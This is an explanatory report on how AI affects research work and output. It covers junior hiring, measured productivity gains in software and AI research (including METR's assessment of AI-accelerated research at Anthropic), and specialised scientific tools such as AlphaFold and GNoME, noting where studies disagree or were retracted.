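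Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with employment gains before the computer revolution, but with losses after the 1960s. Liu and colleagues expect AI to shift demand towards occupations with lower pay and less education, which would reduce relative demand for most research jobs. But they assume that AI mainly automates cognitive tasks that don't require much experience. Their prediction is also about relative demand, so research employment could still grow if AI raised demand for labour overall.

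### Hiring of junior and senior staff

The best-known evidence that AI affects hiring comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked individual workers monthly up to September 2025. After controlling for firm-wide changes, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it. The economists revised the paper in August 2026, and Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) indicates that the central finding still held.

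Software seems to follow the same pattern. US listings for software jobs rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers fell 20%, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

Government survey data point in the same direction, but less clearly. Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households, to track how often 22- to 25-year-olds start new jobs. After ChatGPT came out, their rate of starting jobs in highly exposed occupations averaged 14% below its 2022 level. The fall was only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such fall. Unemployment among highly exposed workers of all ages did not rise noticeably compared with unexposed workers. Anthropic estimates that its method would have detected a difference of about one percentage point.

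Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same government survey to study June to August 2026, when they thought AI might be common enough at work to have a visible effect. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

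These findings can all be true, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job may take one in another field or go back to university, which lowers young people's employment in programming without raising unemployment. That would still matter for research, because fewer people would enter technical careers. But the studies cover exposed occupations or graduates in general, and none isolates junior scientists or laboratory staff.

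### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

The fall in junior hiring might have happened without AI. The Federal Reserve raised US interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, as ChatGPT was spreading. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that pay off years later, as many software and research projects do. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) raises the possibility that the fall in the number of young workers is an after-effect of that boom. Frank and colleagues' paper found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, which large language models can hardly explain.

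Brynjolfsson and colleagues' design rules out the simplest versions of these explanations. If a firm cuts all its hiring because borrowing has become expensive, their controls remove the effect. The results also hold when they leave out technology firms, where over-hiring is an obvious possible cause. It is also unclear why higher interest rates would do more harm to occupations that AI automates than to those it augments.

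But a more specific version of the interest-rate explanation could still be true. A bank facing higher rates might cancel new software projects while keeping its branches fully staffed. If it then didn't replace junior programmers who left, the data would show falling employment among young workers in an exposed occupation at a firm outside the technology industry. AI seems more likely than not to explain part of the decline, particularly given the difference between automation and augmentation, but the studies don't establish how much.

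### Fewer juniors now, fewer experienced researchers later

If companies hire fewer juniors, they could slowly run short of experienced researchers. For example, suppose an industry hires 100 junior researchers a year, all of whom become senior ten years after being hired and retire after thirty. If it starts hiring only 80 a year, the number of senior researchers doesn't change for the first ten years, but it is 10% lower after twenty years and 20% lower after thirty. Once companies noticed the shortage, they would need another ten years to train replacements.

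The hiring data provide some evidence for the first step, a drop in junior jobs in exposed occupations, but mainly for technical and office work in general. The rest is conjecture, since nobody yet knows whether the drop will last or whether companies will still need as many senior researchers once AI improves further.

It is also unclear how much people learn from the tasks AI is taking over. MindLounge argues that beginners learn the trade through routine work, since proofreading other people's reports teaches them how good ones are written. In research, the equivalent might be cleaning data or fixing other people's code. This is plausible, but AI could also let beginners start on harder problems sooner. Early-career researchers already use it more than their seniors do. In Liu and colleagues' historical data, the youngest workers already in an occupation benefited especially from having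 technology concentrated in a few tasks.

Universities will keep training scientists whatever companies do, which should limit the damage in fields where most researchers have a PhD. Company research is more vulnerable, because most of its US researchers have no PhD and many presumably learn much of the job at work. Each company also has a reason to leave the training to others, since a junior it trains may soon work for a competitor.

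## Measured productivity gains in software and AI research

Software development scores near the top for exposure, and it makes up close to half of the research that American companies both pay for and carry out. It is also much easier to measure than other research, because programmers work in systems that log every change. Developers record each small piece of finished work as a "commit". A "pull request" proposes adding one or more commits to the shared code, and a colleague normally reviews it before merging it. The team periodically packages the current code as a "release" for other people to install.

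Economists and computer scientists have measured AI's effect at all of these points. The effect is usually large for code and much smaller for finished software, so it matters which one a headline figure describes.

### Time per task

In a 2023 experiment, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed, finished 55.8% faster, according to the review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*. A program like this is an easy case, though, because it doesn't have to fit into existing code. Google's trial, published in 2024, found that AI cut the time per task by 21%.

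METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, has studied experienced developers working on open-source projects they know well. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

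That result is now out of date, but it has been hard to replace. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents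 at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

### Code changes per developer

Counting finished tasks avoids some of these problems because nobody has to time the work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers received an AI code-completion tool. Developers who used it finished 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

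The best study of the effects of AI agents, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a single mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit how much staff could use AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the firm attributed about 90% of them to AI.

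To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%. Output rose further as developers used AI more, reaching 1.46 times its original level at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once. It might reflect better models or AI reviewers, or something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the firm's output by between 1.5 and 2.1.

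Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two stricter methods, which compare new AI users only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of 14% to 18% that were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds up over time. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the gain is still much less certain than its direction.

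Developers don't seem to have hit the target by splitting the same work into more pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But AI tends to write longer code than people do, so more lines don't necessarily mean that more got done, and the study did not measure the value of the additional code. The firm's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

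The gains varied a lot within the firm. Output roughly tripled among the heaviest AI users, while light users gained nothing. This difference may arise because productive developers find more uses for AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may help explain METR's first result, because its developers were also working on mature code.

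Studies disagree about which developers gain most from AI. Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, while He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, searched more than 30 million commits for AI-written functions (short blocks of code). They estimated that AI helped write about a third of new functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

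### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. They matched each new AI user with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks.

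The study covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete an assigned task alone. The table shows the tools' combined effect.

| Measure | Output with AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

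The estimated increase in commits is 180%, the figure press reports often quote, but the increase in releases is only 30%. Each total is the sum of separate estimates for the different kinds of tool. For commits, these are 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents working alongside the developer and 34% for agents working alone. The release total excludes agents working alone, because they can't publish releases themselves. It also covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI.

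These figures are averages of each person's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Working alongside an agent raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. The 62% figure is probably a better guide to full-time development work.

People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits did show a lasting rise of 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines. Even if that whole rise came from timing, timing would explain less than a quarter of the 109%.

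The two studies of agents differ on why the gains grow. Demirer et al. found that gains among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. He et al. found that output rose with accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new models came out. That comparison is weak, however, because only 36 developers at the firm they studied still worked without AI after the last release. Better models and practice could both matter. If models matter more, a company that adopts AI late should catch up quickly.

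### Review, integration and demand

Review is the most visible obstacle to turning code into a product. At He and colleagues' firm, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The firm coped mostly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20% longer than other changes to get from the first review to merging.

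This does not seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality, since developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before. But the study could not measure whether working code would be hard to understand or modify later.

Before a release, developers also have to combine changes, test them together and decide whether the result is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI-written output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so extra code adds little unless people also do more of it. However, AI is starting to do some of this work. Agents working alone raised pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits, because they can open a pull request without waiting for anyone.

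The release figure may also understate the gain, because a team that publishes one release a month could put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often.

Some of the extra software is released to the public, but few people use it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to around 100,000 in April 2026. New apps in Google's store and new extensions for its Chrome browser increased too. But total use of new products in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people have limited time to find and try them.

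The app-store evidence is less discouraging for research and development than it looks, because the data leave out software that companies sell to other businesses or write for their own use. That includes most of the programs researchers depend on. A new tool for analysing battery tests can be valuable even if only 20 people use it. Review and integration would still slow its development, but it would not have to compete for attention with 100,000 other apps.

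### AI companies' own research

AI companies also use these tools on their own work, much of which is programming. According to Thomas Kwa, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, studied 41 contributors to the code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and estimated how long their work would have taken an engineer without AI. The share of their working days that produced at least 24 hours' worth of work rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, since nobody timed an engineer doing the same work without AI.

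Researchers who produce eight times as much code are not necessarily doing eight times as much research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of planning and checking. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that people now produce a lot of code they would not have bothered with before. Kwa has tried to estimate the researchers' productivity gain from the eightfold figure, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

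Asking people about their own productivity raises a similar problem. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers about how much faster they finished tasks with AI and, separately, how much more their work was worth to them or their team. AI might, for example, build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time for a project that hardly needs one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

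Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their own speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

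### Measuring the pace of AI progress

A company's overall research speed is even harder to measure, because it depends on computing power as well as people. One approach is to track how fast the company's models improve, then work out how much of any acceleration comes from AI. METR staff tried this at Anthropic over eleven weeks and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

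METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index that combines models' scores on many tests, they improved 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

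*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, most of which outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

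Anthropic's account is close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, Anthropic's models would have to be improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI would have to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

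The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to isolate AI's contribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is roughly 80% of a doubling. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would imply an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.4 times. The estimate surprised the forecasters. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%.

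Lifland and colleagues stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Researchers who write code faster still have to share the same computers for their experiments. As an illustration, if the speed of progress were proportional to the square root of employees' output, they would have to become 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

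Most of the index's tests have clear right answers, so models could be improving more slowly at open-ended research. The index also covers only one company over one year, when better models may already be helping to build their successors. Still, it is the closest thing available to a measure of finished output in AI research. The gap between an eightfold increase in code and roughly twice the progress also resembles the drop from commits to releases on GitHub, although the two sets of figures cover different periods and are not directly comparable.

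### Why software moves first

Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that AI already helps with the design stage of research in many fields. Software is different because its testing is digital too. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, thousands of times if necessary. In drug development, AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, but clinical trials still take ten years or more and cost about $2 billion per drug.

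People can also trust an agent with a large job more readily when its work is easy to test. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the tasks need few new ideas. Rewriting a program in another language fits these conditions because the old version shows what the new one should do, whereas a decision about which program to write is much harder to test.

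AI research falls between software and laboratory science in how easily AI can speed it up. Its experiments run on computers, so an agent can start one, read the results and adjust the next without physical lab work. But some ideas can be tested only by training large models, which can occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks.

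## What specialised AI tools have done for scientific discovery

Outside software, the best evidence that AI can speed up research comes from specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Most of these tools help with searching. There are far more possible antibiotics or battery materials than any laboratory could test, so researchers have to guess which ones are worth testing. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) see this kind of search as the central challenge of frontier science, and think AI could transform science mainly by making the search easier.

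### How a specialised tool narrows a search

To build such a tool, developers train a model on past results, such as a list of molecules and whether each one stopped a bacterium from growing. The model finds patterns that link a molecule's structure to the outcome. It then scores untested molecules, and researchers test those with the highest scores. They can add the new results to the training data and repeat the process.

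Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 molecules, of which 1,000 would work, and it wants to find ten that do. If it tests molecules at random, its hit rate is 1% and it needs about 1,000 tests. Now suppose a model picks out 4,000 molecules, of which 800 work. The hit rate among these is 20%, so the laboratory needs only about 50 tests. At $200 a test, the cost falls from $200,000 to $10,000.

The model in this example misses a fifth of the good molecules, and four out of five of its picks fail, but it is still useful because testing at random is much worse.

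A search can still take many tests if good candidates are very rare. If only ten of the 100,000 molecules worked and the model made errors at the same rates, it would pick about eight good molecules and 3,200 bad ones. The laboratory would need about 400 tests to find each molecule that works. That is far fewer than the 10,000 it would need without the model, but it may still be too many if each test takes a month.

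### What AlphaFold predicts, and what it replaced

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but working out the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that researchers have solved and published around 130,000 unique protein structures since the 1970s. That is less than 0.1% of the proteins with known sequences.

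AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned partly from structures that researchers had already solved, and it compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other organisms. Patterns in how these sequences vary give clues about which amino acids sit close together once the chain has folded.

A regular competition tests predictions of protein structures against experimental structures that the organisers have not yet released. Its assessors treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experimental result. Up to 2016, the winners' average score rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021 with 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it had published more than 200 million.

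Hill and Stein found that structural biologists continued to solve structures through these slow, expensive experiments at about the same rate, and barely shifted towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly. One reason is that the predictions still contain errors. In a comparison of about 100 structures that Hill and Stein cite, roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need to know its shape when a particular molecule is attached. Another possible reason is that scientists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

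AlphaFold did replace part of the work in these experiments. In the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is much easier if they have a starting model, which can be the known structure of a similar protein or an AlphaFold prediction. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut for just under half of the X-ray structures with no similar solved protein, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, more than half of the starting models for such proteins came from AlphaFold.

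### What happened to later research

Other studies do find more laboratory work on protein structures after AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For fully covered proteins, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41%. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher.

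These results don't necessarily contradict Hill and Stein's flat total. If laboratories moved their effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, research on the second group would grow relative to the first even if the total stayed the same. Researchers who adopted AlphaFold might also have done more experiments even without it, although the report tried to compare them with similar people. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the report an independent analysis, but the Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges that the company supported it.

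Studies disagree more sharply about whether AlphaFold has led researchers to study less familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans found that experiments on proteins with at least one solved structure rose by 64%, while first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise. Researchers produced more structures of proteins in new poses or attached to other molecules, but fewer with entirely new folds. This worries Mohnen and Gans partly because today's experiments will be the training data for the next generation of tools. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found instead that AlphaFold users' structures were more unusual than other researchers' structures. Mohnen and Gans's result is probably more reliable because it doesn't depend on who chose to use AlphaFold. But the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well also differ from the rest in other ways, and their method can only partly correct for this.

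Research on what proteins do, as opposed to their shape, seems to have spread to less familiar proteins. AlphaFold revealed little about proteins whose structures researchers had already solved and a lot about the others, so Hill and Stein compared the two groups. Excluding papers that report new structures, papers about previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers about solved ones after AlphaFold's release. The gap had grown to more than 35% by 2024, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

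The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years trying to find out how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that a protein on the egg was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein that nobody had linked to reproduction. The prediction led her team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise the egg, and they ran experiments to check.

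However, a relative increase could mean that biologists changed what they study without producing more research overall. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's figures suggest that this shift explains much of the increase. Researchers linked to AlphaFold 2 published only 2.5% more papers, and laboratories linked to it published 5.1% more. Their work was also 23% to 34% more likely to be cited in a patent, but this increase was about the same for other leading advances in the field.

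### Drug discovery

In drug discovery, specialised AI is most useful for finding molecules that act on a disease and improving the best ones, because there are many candidates and laboratory tests are fairly quick.

Specialised AI tools are well suited to the search for new antibiotics. Agrawal and colleagues mention an AI search that found a candidate against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes infections in hospitals and resists many existing drugs. The scientists who ran the search tested about 7,500 molecules on the bacterium, trained a model on the results, and used the model to choose more molecules to test. One of these, abaucin, controlled an infection in mice. In *Google Antigravity*, Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026) presented a system of AI agents that, within hours, finds and ranks new antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that can kill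 microbes. Researchers still have to find out whether such candidates are safe and effective in patients.

Trials in people have had mixed results. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published a small trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company had used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups, and it was designed mainly to test safety. In the same year, another AI drug company, Recursion, dropped a treatment for abnormal blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

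A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and human trials account for much of that time. Hill and Stein give the HIV drug saquinavir as an example of fast development. Researchers published the structure of the protein it blocks in 1989, and US regulators, who had sped up their reviews because of the AIDS epidemic, approved the drug in 1995. A project that started when the AlphaFold 2 predictions came out in July 2021 would normally produce a drug between 2031 and 2036. The lack of approved drugs based on those predictions is therefore only weak evidence that the predictions are useless.

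Early-stage research should respond sooner, but in the three years after AlphaFold's release, Hill and Stein found no increase in tests of whether potential drugs bind to the proteins with newly predicted structures. Their estimates are noisy, and the data leave out much of the research that companies keep private. They suspect that biologists need to learn which of these proteins matter in disease before testing drugs against them.

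### GNoME's new materials

Google DeepMind's GNoME searches for crystals that should be stable, meaning they don't tend to break down into other compounds. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated more than a billion candidates, many by swapping elements in known crystals. A model estimated each candidate's energy and discarded the unpromising ones. Physics simulations then checked the rest, and the results became training data for the model.

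After six rounds, over 80% of the crystals that GNoME selected were stable in simulation when it was given the arrangement of the atoms, and 33% when it was given only the chemical formula. The rate in earlier work was about 1%. Raising the rate from 1% to 80% cuts the number of simulations needed to find 1,000 stable crystals from about 100,000 to 1,250. These savings were in computer simulations, not laboratory experiments.

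Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when also compared with one another, which raised the number of known stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000. Google DeepMind (2023) compared the discovery to about 800 years' worth of knowledge.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds in the database that were at once new, possible to make and useful. Each of ten entries they picked at random had essentially the same structure as a known compound.

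Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection is that GNoME can list a familiar mixture as a new, ordered compound. Some elements, such as terbium and samarium, are so alike that they normally mix at random within a crystal. The simulations, however, describe matter at absolute zero, where they can give each element its own fixed positions. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted about 42,000 entries, or 11% of the database, that contain highly radioactive elements, some of which exist only in minute quantities.

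Cheetham and Seshadri argue that a compound becomes a "material" only when it can do something useful. Merchant and colleagues listed 528 promising conductors of lithium ions, which batteries need, but Cheetham and Seshadri think the chemistry of the examples in the paper would make them unstable in a battery. They still found GNoME's chemical compositions credible and the underlying approach sound.

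Google DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all the paper's claims. It said that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design, and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Merchant and colleagues had counted 736 of these, and *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identified 17 structures in the database that chemists had made recently. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict crystals that exist, but if chemists made them independently, GNoME did not save them any work.

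Later research mostly supports the objection about mixed atoms. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) cites studies suggesting that most GNoME structures are prone to such mixing. The paper directly matched only 0.73% of a sample of GNoME's stable structures to a known disordered compound, but it treats that figure as a minimum because the databases of disordered compounds are incomplete.

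Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates materials with chosen properties, had the same problem. To demonstrate the tool, Microsoft presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as new, and a laboratory made it. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that chemists already knew the compound and that it was in MatterGen's training data. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) still lists disorder as a difficult problem for such tools.

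### The materials study that MIT disavowed

None of this shows whether AI helps a company turn more candidates into products. For a few months, a paper by an MIT doctoral student seemed to answer that question. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in randomly ordered waves. The scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

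The paper was what economists had been looking for, a randomised study in a real laboratory, with results that extended to prototypes. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

These figures are now unusable, even as a rough guide. After an internal review, MIT announced on 16 May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from its preprint server and said the author was no longer at the university. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists thanked in the paper, said people should not rely on its findings in academic or public discussion.

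Other work repeated the numbers from Toner-Rodgers's paper while they still looked sound. A forecast or review from late 2024 or early 2025 that mentions a 44% gain in materials discovery probably took the figure from there. The claim that top scientists gained far more than weaker ones comes from the same paper and is no more reliable.

### More papers, on narrower topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, 2024) is the largest study of AI across the sciences. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified about 311,000 such papers,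 or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period studied was before large language models, so the results mainly concern older and more specialised methods.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Research teams that used AI were smaller, averaging two junior members instead of nearly three.

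Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another model to place each paper in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the spread of equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers. The spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

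Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data, while funding and a topic's earlier impact made little difference. They fear that science will neglect questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena. Mohnen and Gans's evidence from protein research also supports this concern.

The threefold difference in output is a poor estimate of what AI does for a scientist. Better-funded or more ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new methods. The gap could also be partly statistical, because someone who writes more papers has more chances to write one that uses AI. If 0.75% of papers used AI purely at random, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 7% for a scientist with ten. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers,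 but accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Papers rose by 2.5% among AlphaFold users, so most of the threefold gap probably comes from differences in who uses AI.

AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, but this doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by that much. When AI papers were under 1% of the total, they could hardly have changed the overall range much. The narrowing would matter more if most scientists came to work this way. The method also misses AI use that a title or abstract doesn't mention, which probably includes a lot of recent help with writing and code.

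### Where specialised tools work

The more successful searches had many past results to learn from, a clear target to predict and a reliable way to check the answer.

| Search | Past data | What the model predicts | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Solved structures and related sequences | The protein's shape | Compare with an experimental structure |
| Antibiotics | Tests of thousands of molecules on a bacterium | Whether a molecule stops its growth | Test it on the bacterium |
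| GNoME | Databases of crystals, plus new simulations | The crystal's energy | Simulate it, then try to make it |

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson reach a similar conclusion from AlphaFold, that AI can enable progress on a bottleneck that is clearly defined and has existing data. GNoME also met these conditions, and it became very good at predicting which crystals would pass a simulation. But chemists wanted new compounds they could make and use, which is a different target. AlphaFold's target was much closer to what biologists needed.

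Past data is probably the hardest condition to meet. AlphaFold could learn from decades of experiments because structural biologists put their results in a shared public archive. Reproducing its roughly 130,000 unique structures would cost about $13 billion, at $100,000 each. Few fields have a comparable archive, and companies often keep their results private, especially the failures.

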